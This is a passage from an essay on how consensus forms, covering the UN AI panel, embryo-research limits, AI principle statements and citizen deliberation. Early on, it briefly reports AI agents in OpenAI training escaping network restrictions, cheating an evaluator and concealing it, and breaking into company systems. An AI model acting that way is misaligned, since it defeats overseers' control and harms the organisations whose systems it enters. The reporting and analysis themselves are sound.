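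The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. This is close to the dilemma Collingridge described in 1980.

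The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in its report that the findings represent a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This is reasonable for forty people working quickly. But the panel did not publish how many members supported each finding, so readers cannot tell whether a given finding had the support of forty members or twenty-five.

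In September the panel issued a brief on an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The brief makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* page.

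In its bolder press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It is hard to know how many of the forty members would put it that way. IPCC authors and governments spend a week on the text that most people will read, partly to avoid this kind of uncertainty.

### Three documents, overlapping experts

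The International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the UN panel's report broadly agree that the methods for testing and controlling advanced AI are inadequate. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the groups behind them overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore document and co-chairs the UN panel. The UN panel's members also include Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee to the safety report's 2025 advisory panel, and Leslie Teo, who contributed to the Singapore document.

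The texts overlap as well. The Singapore documents draw their research proposals partly from the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel cites the same report as its source for the evidence dilemma. In Condorcet's terms, these are at least partly members of one school voting several times. This is not improper, because a small field has few leading experts and assessments should use earlier ones. The conclusion may well be correct, but its support must come from the underlying studies, because the number of panels that repeat it adds fairly little.

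### Criticisms of the UN panel

A week after the July report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements even though its mandate was to document them. They asked it to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it handles minority views. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not opposed to the idea.

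The complaint seems fair, because the report has a section for evidence gaps but none for disagreements among the panel's members. The panel could point to its list of gaps, which includes AI's effects on jobs and how far AI helps people make biological weapons. But that list covers questions the members agree nobody can answer yet, so it leaves out questions that members answer differently. The omission should be easy to fix in the next annual report, due by May 2027.

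Other criticisms concern the panel's independence. The UN requires members to disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues want the declarations published, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts. They also note that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, though they do not regard this as evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel was close to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Four members could not outvote the rest, but published declarations would let outsiders check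 whether industry ties go further.

The panel's relationship with governments is also unsettled. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the bloc wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and membership, while richer countries opposed any channel for influence. The resulting resolution set no process for deciding the panel's rules of procedure, whereas in the IPCC a meeting of all member states decides them. The panel has thereby avoided the charge that governments soften its findings, but no government has accepted those findings, so any of them can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

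Like the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on AI has been accused of narrowing what it reports so that its experts can agree. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, cites the panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", and Salvaggio argues that dropping people from the definition makes it easier to overlook the companies responsible for a system. However, Salvaggio acknowledges that elsewhere in the report the panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Tucker and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that the panel gave too much prominence to catastrophic risks and too little to everyday harms. The panel could answer both criticisms by explaining how it chose its topics.

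Critics also disputed the September brief. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the incident was a failure of security and oversight for which existing liability law is the remedy. The panel partly agrees. It says in its press release that the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", but it also argues that training methods can give agents goals of their own, which better security alone would not address.

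Both sides accept most of the facts of the incident but describe them in different terms, so Miller's first condition fails. The second is only partly met, because much of the evidence about advanced AI comes from the companies that build it. For the brief, the panel could also draw on an investigation by METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. The panel best meets the third condition, because its 19 women and 21 men come from every UN region and several disciplines. Its agreement is therefore some evidence about AI's risks, but weaker evidence than climate scientists' agreement that people are warming the planet, which rests on many more independent measurements.

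### Does AI have a way to form consensus?

In his 2025 paper, Bommasani divides the path from research to policy into three tasks: producing evidence, synthesizing it, and forming a consensus about what it shows. He thinks the International AI Safety Report synthesizes evidence well, but he found a "complete void" when he looked for anyone forming a consensus. A synthesis records existing agreement, while forming a consensus requires experts to meet repeatedly, argue about the evidence and sometimes change their minds.

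Bommasani wrote before the UN panel existed, and the panel fills only part of the gap. Its members debated in a three-day meeting and more than 60 online sessions, but its mandate is to synthesize existing research. It plans to consult outside experts more widely only now that its preliminary report is out, whereas IPCC authors get outside comments before they publish. Researchers who took no part in the discussion have little reason to treat the outcome as their own.

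He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, take on the task. It could set up a year-round working group, invite papers that try to resolve disputes, and hold debates, surveying attendees before and after. He suggests starting with questions on which regulators need technical advice, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models a law should cover. Some researchers favor computing-power thresholds, others consider them a poor measure of risk, and others would use them only alongside other criteria.

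He concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could deal with this. Solomon's work suggests that timing could also be a problem. The NIH panels mostly failed because they met after specialists had made up their minds, while a conference on AI risk might meet before there is enough evidence to decide anything, as the mammography panel arguably did. Bommasani answers that experts who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to find out more. For example, researchers who disagree about how dangerous openly released AI models are mostly accept that they should measure how much risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it.

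The surveys before and after a debate would be easy to try, but if the answers shifted, it would be unclear whether attendees had heard a good argument or merely noticed which side got more applause. NeurIPS could learn more by asking people anonymously which argument changed their minds, and by asking the same question again a few months later.

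## Writing principles that people with different values can accept

Expert panels can often narrow a disagreement about facts by collecting more evidence. Evidence helps much less when people disagree about the moral status of an embryo, or about how much freedom to give up for safety. To share a set of principles, these people need a text they can accept without settling those questions first.

### Rawls and Sunstein

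In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that people in a free society will always hold different "comprehensive doctrines", meaning whole outlooks on life such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. They can still reach what he called an overlapping consensus, in which each side accepts the same political principles for reasons drawn from its own outlook, not merely as a truce. A Catholic may support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, an atheist because the state should not judge beliefs, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery.

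Rawls applied the idea only to the basic principles of a constitution, and only to people with "reasonable" doctrines, who accept that others can disagree with them in good faith. The standard is demanding because everyone in the consensus needs a moral reason to accept the same principle, and on some questions one side has no such reason.

Cass Sunstein's 1995 article "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" describes a less demanding kind of agreement. Sunstein started with judges, who can often agree that a particular protester should win, and on a narrow reason for it, even if they would never agree on a theory of free speech. People can also accept an abstract principle, such as equality, while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein thought that leaving the deepest questions alone saves time and shows respect, since nobody has to watch a court reject their most basic beliefs.

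People who agree on an outcome but not on the reasons for it know what to do now, but tend to have little to guide them when circumstances change. People who agree only on an abstract principle may find at the first hard case that they never agreed on what to do. Sunstein also conceded that people who avoid discussing their reasons can leave an unjust practice unexamined.

### The Belmont commissioners

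In 1972, newspapers revealed that US government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Congress responded by creating a commission on the ethics of research on human beings. Its eleven members came from medicine, law, science and ethics and held varied religious and secular views. Albert Jonsen was a member, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin was a consultant.

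In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin recalled that the commissioners usually agreed as long as they discussed particular kinds of research, such as a study that exposed children to a small risk. When the commissioners explained their conclusions, they gave different and sometimes incompatible reasons. By this account, their agreements were of Sunstein's first kind, on cases.

Jonsen and Toulmin were defending a method of ethics that starts from cases, so they had a motive to remember the meetings this way. Tom Beauchamp, who drafted much of the commission's best-known text, the Belmont Report, thought they had underrated the role of principles. He noted that in the transcripts the commissioners used principles to argue about cases and also tested those principles against cases.

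Both accounts fit the order in which the commission worked. It made recommendations on research with fetuses, prisoners and children before it finished the Belmont Report in 1978. The report has three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. On their own, these are vague enough for almost anyone to accept. But the commissioners had spent years deciding what the principles meant in practice, and the report connects them, respectively, to getting informed consent, weighing risks against benefits, and choosing subjects fairly.

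### The 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos in a laboratory, and some wanted to do research on embryos they did not transfer to a woman. People who believed an embryo has a right to life from fertilization thought such research was close to killing. Others saw the embryo as a cluster of cells and thought research on it might help infertile couples.

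In 1982 the British government asked a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend a policy. In their 1984 report, the members chose to address "how it is right to treat the human embryo" rather than decide when a person begins to exist. A majority recommended allowing research under license for up to 14 days after fertilization. An American advisory board had suggested the same limit in 1979.

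The committee had a biological reason for choosing roughly that time. At about 15 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks the body's future axis. Before then an embryo can split into twins, so some people find it hard to regard it as one individual. But the members admitted that development is continuous and that no single stage is the obvious place to stop. Medical bodies had suggested several other limits, including the end of implantation and day 17, when the nervous system begins to form. The committee chose a fixed day because "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". Warnock later pointed out that everybody can count to fourteen, whereas scientists might argue about whether a streak had appeared.

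People could accept the 14-day limit for different reasons. Some cared about twinning, others cared about the nervous system, and others wanted research to go ahead and thought the public would tolerate it only with a firm limit. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* quotes a description of the limit as "a public policy tool", designed to make room for research while showing respect for diverse views.

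But it was never an overlapping consensus, because people who believed in a right to life from fertilization had no reason of their own to accept day 14. Three committee members dissented and opposed all embryo research. Four more accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but objected to creating embryos for research, so the recommendation to allow this passed by only nine to seven.

In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but its opponents used up the available time and it never became law. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to the limit. The limit probably helped change members' minds, but so did five years of campaigning by scientists and patients, and it is hard to separate their effects.

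The resulting Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act was the first law of its kind, according to *Modernising fertility law* (2023) by the HFEA, the regulator that the Act created. The law turned the recommendation into a rule an inspector can check. Researchers must stop growing an embryo at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, and anyone who continues can go to prison. By 2016 at least a dozen countries had a similar law, and scientists in several others, including China and the United States, followed the limit as a guideline.

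### Why the limit lasted

For most of this time, nobody could have broken the rule because researchers could keep human embryos alive for only about seven days. In *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, the legal scholar Greely (2022) therefore calls the limit "a truly academic issue" during that period. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics, goes further in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, asking whether the rule was ever a moral constraint or just a signal that some things are off limits to scientists, even things they could not do anyway.

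In 2016 a British and an American team each kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. Both stopped before the 14-day limit, though no federal law required the Americans to. In 2019 Chinese scientists grew monkey embryos for about 20 days, so human embryos could probably have survived past day 14 too. No laboratory is known to have tried. About ten years of compliance is good evidence that scientists respected the limit, but much weaker evidence than 36 years would have been.

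Support for the 14-day limit on embryo research weakened soon after experiments came close to it in 2016. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* describes a later expert workshop that did not find a clear enough scientific case for Parliament to change the law. But in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. It advised countries to consult the public before allowing such research and did not propose a new limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands later recommended 28 days, according to *Human embryo research* by the law firm Bristows.

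In November 2024 the HFEA's board proposed letting researchers apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). After a long review that included a public dialogue, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British ethics body, recommended a limit of 30 days in December 2026. Each research team would have to justify a time limit for its own project, which the HFEA would enforce. Either proposal would require Parliament to change the law.

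Scientists want to study this period because they know little about it. Before day 14 they can study embryos in the laboratory, and after about day 28 they can study donated tissue from miscarriages and abortions. In between, the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes, and the heart and other organs begin to form. According to *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the review, the working group chose 30 days to improve the chance of observing the end of that closure. It also considered 56 days, but the public was less supportive.

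The case for changing the 14-day limit shows the weakness of an agreement without shared reasons. Someone who chose day 14 because of twinning has no reason to move it, since the biology is the same as in 1984. Someone who mainly wanted public trust can accept any clear limit that the public accepts, and someone who wanted to make room for research now wants more room. The limit also gives little guidance on embryo-like structures that scientists grow from stem cells, because they have no day of fertilization to count from.

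Opponents suspect that any limit will move once scientists reach it. *CI*, a statement by the Christian Institute, a campaign group that opposes the extension, calls the proposal "a moral outrage". Benjamin Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar whom 许 quotes, accepts that later experiments would probably produce many discoveries, but he thinks this does not justify abandoning an ethical boundary, because people also forbid some valuable experiments on consenting adults. Smajdor adds that the public heard about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain most directly.

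Greely's proposal partly answers the worry about a moving limit. He would allow research for the first four or five weeks, the period for which donated embryos are very hard to get, so the argument for a longer limit weakens once other tissue is available. The argument may not disappear, though, because at 56 days researchers could study how organs interact and how alcohol affects them.

The 14-day limit seems to have lasted mainly because it didn't hold back anyone's research until 2016. A more general principle has lasted better, which is that the law should allow embryo research but set a clear limit that scientists cannot change by themselves. Both British proposals keep that principle, and the chair of the Nuffield working group said that having a limit had contributed enormously to public trust. The revision has also been orderly so far, since the scientists who want a longer limit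 are asking Parliament for it and obeying the law while they wait.

### Breadth and content in AI principles

The Warnock committee gave vague reasons for a precise rule. People who write principles for AI have mostly agreed on general words instead of precise rules.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organized a conference on AI at Asilomar in January 2017. The organizers collected principles from earlier reports, and the attendees discussed and revised them in small groups. The organizers then surveyed the attendees and kept only the principles that at least 90% agreed with. Twenty-three passed, and their endorsers included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis.

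A 90% rule rewards vagueness. Suppose all 100 attendees accept a bare principle, and each added detail loses the support of five more people. The principle still passes with two details, when it has 90 supporters, but fails with three, when it has 85. The quickest way to rescue it is to delete a detail. Under one of the 23 principles, teams that develop AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The heads of competing laboratories could all endorse it because it does not define corner-cutting or name anyone to judge it. Several of them now lead companies that are in the kind of race the principle was meant to prevent.

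Governments soon wrote their own texts. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the OECD's AI principles, which cover inclusive growth, human-centered values, transparency, safety and accountability. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a longer recommendation on the ethics of AI.

The UNESCO text is an exception to the pattern because some of its clauses oppose specific practices, such as governments using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China and other states that watch their citizens closely still joined the consensus, presumably because the recommendation isn't binding and each state can decide what counts as mass surveillance. Drafters can therefore get wide agreement on substantive principles if they don't make them binding.

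A long list of supporters can also give a false impression of who helped write a text. Okolo and Raji (2026) observe in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the OECD principles and similar frameworks are spreading, although most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America had no part in them. When the African Union wrote a strategy in 2024, it included values such as Ubuntu, a southern African idea that people depend on one another. It also gave more weight to environmental damage, which mining and oil companies have caused in several African countries. A country may sincerely adopt principles that others wrote, but it would probably have written a different list itself.

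### Shared words, different meanings

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents that set out AI principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered and how to apply it.

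*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that words such as "fairness" can hide deep political disagreement. For example, suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the lender knows that 80 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay.

| Meaning of "fair" | Loans to group 1 | Loans to group 2 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 80 | 40 | The first group gets twice as many loans |
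| Approve the same share of each group | 60 | 60 | The lender refuses 20 people who would repay and lends to 20 who would not |

Both lenders could accept the principle that AI should be fair. They agree about the facts, so more research would not resolve their disagreement.

Mittelstadt also compared AI with medicine, where short lists of principles have worked better. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient. They have a long professional tradition, tested ways of applying principles, and courts and licensing boards that can punish them. AI developers mostly lacked these in 2019. Another difference may be that the Belmont Report set out its principles after the commission writing it had agreed on many cases, while most AI principles had few agreed cases to start from.

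The shared words still have some value. A government that has endorsed transparency has to explain itself when it keeps a system secret, and critics can quote its own words back to it. But the endorsement is only weak evidence of what the government will do.

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national AI strategies for the presence or absence of various goals, methods and principles, and found the same pattern.

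| Element | Strategies that include it (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | fewer than 35 each |
| Public consultation; legislation and regulation | fewer than 30 each |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |

They call this "divergence-within-convergence", and warn that governments may lose public trust if they use ethical language without acting on it. The counts are rough, because a strategy with one sentence on ethics scores the same as one with a whole chapter. A government that leaves human rights out of its AI strategy may also protect them in its laws. The study covers only strategies in English and counts some countries' updates separately. Even so, governments that wrote about ethics could have added human rights or a plan to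 consult the public, and most did not.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Nine years after its Asilomar conference, FLI tried a different way to get broad agreement on substantive principles. In January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans to ratify a text that participants had written in earlier workshops. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that nobody knew who else was coming until they arrived, and that FLI deliberately invited no one from the AI industry. Of the attendees, 94% approved the least popular clause.

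FLI published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. Its 33 clauses come under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Some clauses are much more specific than others.

| Clause | What an outsider could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No legal personhood for AI | Whether a law or court has granted it | When a system would "deserve" personhood |
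| Labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work | Whether a realistic fake video has a label | Who has to add the label |
| Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or prohibited systems aimed at children | Whether such a law exists | How much harm is catastrophic |
| No superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe, and "strong public buy-in" | Whether a government has banned it | How much agreement is enough, and among whom |
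| Broadly shared prosperity | Very little | Who should get how much |
| "Genuine value creation" | Very little | What is valuable, and to whom |

The clause on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) makes a ban depend on consensus, but sets no threshold. A company might claim consensus when 60% of experts think superintelligence would be safe, while its critics might insist on 95%.

The list of signatories is unusually broad. By December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed, including Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Teachers, actors and evangelical leaders had also signed. People from the industry had no part in the meeting but could add their names later, as DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman did.

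Only organizations and prominent individuals can endorse the full text. Other people can sign Ekō's petition, *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), which asks them to support the five headings, not the 33 clauses. Even a signature on the full text is good evidence of support for the general direction but not for any particular clause, because in the Future of Life Institute's PDF version the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor organization, used the same phrase in a separate statement that puts more emphasis on workers. The Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

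The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters, asked about many of the clauses separately. Seventy-seven percent supported criminal penalties for executives, and 72% agreed that AI should not supplant family, friendship and faith. These percentages are probably too high, because the institute sponsored both the declaration and the poll, and the poll described few drawbacks. The comparison between clauses is still interesting because the more specific one, on criminal penalties, did not get less support.

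One explanation is that a specific proposal mainly loses the support of the people it would burden. Criminal penalties for executives would have almost no effect on voters, pastors and teachers. In 2017, with leading developers taking part, a clause on prison for executives would have had little chance of reaching 90% agreement. In 2026, FLI won broad political support for more substantive principles by leaving out the people who would be most burdened by them. This is a sensible choice for a coalition that wants to put pressure on lawmakers, as the teachers' union president Randi Weingarten told Nguyen she wanted to do. But it means the agreement shows little about what AI companies would accept.

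The coalition is also hard to hold together. Humans First, one of the signatories, held a meeting in New York in March to show that AI was above party politics. A month later it rebranded as a group of "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The 33 clauses don't forbid this, so the signatories could stop working together without any of them leaving the list.

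### One principle at three levels of detail

One clause of the declaration requires powerful AI systems to have an off switch. The table shows three ways to write a similar principle for AI agents. The wording and numbers are invented for illustration.

| Draft | Who could accept it | What would count as a breach | How well it would age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General:** "People should stay in control of AI." | Nearly everyone, including rival companies and governments | Almost nothing that the offender would admit | Very well, because it mentions no technology |
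| **Intermediate:** "Anyone who runs an AI agent should be able to stop it promptly, and should regularly check that they can." | Most companies that already have such controls | Running an agent with no way to stop it, or never testing the controls | Fairly well, though people would argue about "promptly" |
| **Specific:** "A company must be able to stop every copy of an agent it runs within five minutes of an order from a named employee. It must test this every three months and publish the results." | Companies that have worked out the cost and expect competitors to follow the same rule | A missed test, or a stop that takes six minutes | Badly, because five minutes may be far too long for a faster agent |

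The specific draft would also lose the support of some people who share its aim. A hospital might object that stopping an agent suddenly could endanger patients, and the drafters would have to add an exception or proceed without the hospital's support. The general draft avoids this objection only because it doesn't specify what the hospital must do.

The best draft depends on what the agreement is for. A campaign that wants to show broad support can use the general draft. If rival companies will each hold back only when the others do, they need something close to the specific draft so that they can tell whether a competitor is cheating. The intermediate draft suits a group that has agreed on the aim but doesn't know enough to choose the numbers, provided that it also decides who will choose them and when.

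Drafters can discuss specific cases, as the Belmont commissioners did, to find out how much the people who accept the intermediate draft actually agree. Before anyone signs, they could ask each person whether the text would allow an agent that the operator can stop only by cutting the power to a data center, or one that runs overnight with nobody on duty. They could also ask about an agent that has broken into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. If everyone gives the same answers, the drafters can publish the cases with the principle so that later readers know what the signatories meant. If they disagree, the drafters can change the wording or report the split.

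## Bringing the public into the decision

Experts, officials and leaders of organizations write most principles for governing technology, and the citizens who live under them usually hear about the principles afterwards. Pollsters ask citizens for their views, but often before they have thought much about the subject. Organizers of public deliberation give a group of citizens time to study and discuss the subject before asking for their views.

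### Three designs

In the late 1980s the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, adapted NIH's consensus conferences by replacing the expert panel with ordinary citizens (Hendriks, 2005, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*). In the usual format, 12 to 16 people study the subject over two weekends, question experts and officials at a public conference, and write a joint document without a majority vote (Perko, 2025). The panel for a Danish conference on genetically modified food in March 1999 had 14 members and met for four days, according to Participedia.

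A citizens' assembly is larger and usually lasts longer. Organizers invite people at random, then hold a second draw among those who accept, so that the members match the population on characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. The members hear witnesses, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations.

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Several hundred people fill in a questionnaire, spend a weekend in moderated discussions without having to agree on anything, and then fill in the same questionnaire again.

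| | Consensus conference | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | 12–16 | 40–150 | 200 or more |
| Typical time | Two weekends and a public conference | Several weekends | One weekend |
| Result | A joint document | Recommendations, with the votes for each | Private answers before and after |
| Main weakness | Pressure to agree | High cost for a modest sample | Organizers write all the proposals |

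A small panel can easily miss a minority. If 10% of the population belongs to a group, a purely random panel of 14 has a 23% chance (0.9^14) of including none of them. With 40 people, the chance falls to 1.5%. The second draw reduces this problem for characteristics the organizers know about, but not for opinions they forgot to ask about. A panel of 14 is also far too small to measure public opinion. Its margin of error is about 26 percentage points, compared with 4 for a sample of 500.

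The choice of method depends on what the organizer wants to find out. A deliberative poll is the best way to learn what a better-informed public would think of a few known options. A government that needs new proposals would do better with an assembly. One that wants to know whether very different people can accept the same text could try a consensus conference, but it should also ask the panelists privately what they think, because a tired group may sign a document that some members dislike.

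### The Cambridge board

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA experiments at P3, the second-highest of NIH's four levels of containment. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and a local newspaper put the dispute on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. In July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also created a review board and later extended the moratorium.

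The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. He explained in a letter to the council why he had rejected two other kinds of board (City of Cambridge, 1976). On a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two sides would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. A board of biologists would have been hard to fill with people who had not already taken a side, because disagreement among biologists had led to the inquiry.

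Sullivan instead appointed residents "from different walks of life". They included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a nurse, a structural engineer, two former city councillors and a member of a neighborhood committee. The Harvard Crimson's list includes a ninth member, Sheldon Krimsky, an academic who worked on urban and environmental policy. The board was not a random sample or entirely lay. One member was a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases, and Scheffler places Krimsky close to Science for the People, the activist group that had criticized Asilomar. But nobody on the board had done this kind of research or stood to gain from it.

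The members met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports. The scientists at Asilomar had spent three and a half days on a much wider range of experiments.

The board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned its recommendations into law:

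- Researchers working at P3 had to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory.
- Institutions had to train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect whether any had survived in workers' intestines.
- Each institution's safety committee needed a community member with no ties to the institution.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories.
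- Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.
- Nobody could do experiments that needed more protection than this.

Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that the safeguards were strict enough for P4 experiments. The council passed the ordinance 9 to 0 in February 1977. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Vellucci voted for it only after his own proposal for a complete ban had failed, and he filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The council was therefore less united than the vote suggested, but opponents on both sides had lost without calling the process unfair.

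Part of the reason is that the board asked only whether the research was safe for the people of Cambridge. It declared the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering beyond its scope, much as the organizers of Asilomar had. The board also had the council's attention, because the council had to decide what to do when the moratorium expired and had legal power over public health in the city.

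### What the ordinance did for Cambridge

At first the ordinance hindered scientists' research. David Baltimore, who was by then subject to it at MIT, complained that it forbade work that NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists borrowed laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

Companies later came to see an advantage in Cambridge's rules. When Biogen was looking for a site in 1980, an investor warned it about them, but an executive concluded that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while neighboring towns were still uncertain. Biogen's inquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the rules in 1978. The company, which was about to spend millions of dollars on a building, helped the city write a new version. It accepted inspections and fees but resisted having to win public approval again every year. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighboring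 Somerville, which had no rules, and left after 200 alarmed residents came to a meeting.

About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, and the city's committee still meets. The rules probably aren't the main reason for the industry's growth, since Biogen's scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT anyway. Scheffler's evidence does show that strict but predictable rules did not drive the industry out.

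The board's agreement didn't settle the matter for its members' neighbors, or even for all of the members. When Biogen proposed its site, one member came to the hearing as "Mrs. Average Citizen" and said that people in East Cambridge were very frightened of what she called a recombinant DNA factory. The board had judged university laboratories in 1976, and she evidently did not think its conclusions applied to a company growing bacteria in much larger volumes a few years later.

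### GM Nation

In June and July 2003 the British government paid for a national debate called GM Nation, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Unlike the Cambridge board, it was open to almost anyone. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official evaluators, describes how it ran. There were six large meetings, about 40 medium-sized ones and, by the contractors' estimate, more than 600 small local ones. About 20,000 people came, and the organizers received 36,553 completed questionnaires.

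The organizers had tried to keep experts and campaigners from setting the agenda. Months earlier, they had held nine workshops to learn how ordinary citizens thought about the subject, eight of them with people who had no involvement in it. But the main meetings were open, so they attracted people who already cared about the issue. Just over half the participants in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*.

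The evaluators then put the questionnaire to a representative sample of 1,363 people. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) found that public opinion was more divided and ambivalent than the open responses suggested. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it (Ipsos, *GM Food*). The open debate had collected nearly 27 times as many responses, but it was a worse guide to public opinion because its participants were self-selected.

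GM Nation's open meetings seem to have captured the public's caution about GM crops but exaggerated how many people had firmly rejected them. In the survey, 85% thought not enough was known about long-term health effects, and 79% wanted organizations separate from government to regulate GM food. Nick Pidgeon, who led the evaluation, told FoodNavigator that the survey broadly mirrored several of the debate's main conclusions (*British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004).

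The organizers had also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population to meet twice in small groups, two weeks apart. In between, they read about GM crops and kept diaries. They became more convinced of the possible medical benefits but also more worried about the risks, even though scientists sometimes assume that people oppose a technology because they don't know enough about it. On the whole, they wanted to delay GM crops without giving them up forever. The Cambridge board, by contrast, let the research go ahead after learning more about it.

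The government didn't say in advance how it would use the results. Rowe and colleagues conclude that the debate had little influence, because later policy followed other concerns. The poor sample gave ministers an easy excuse to ignore the results, though they might have done so even with a better one.

### America in One Room

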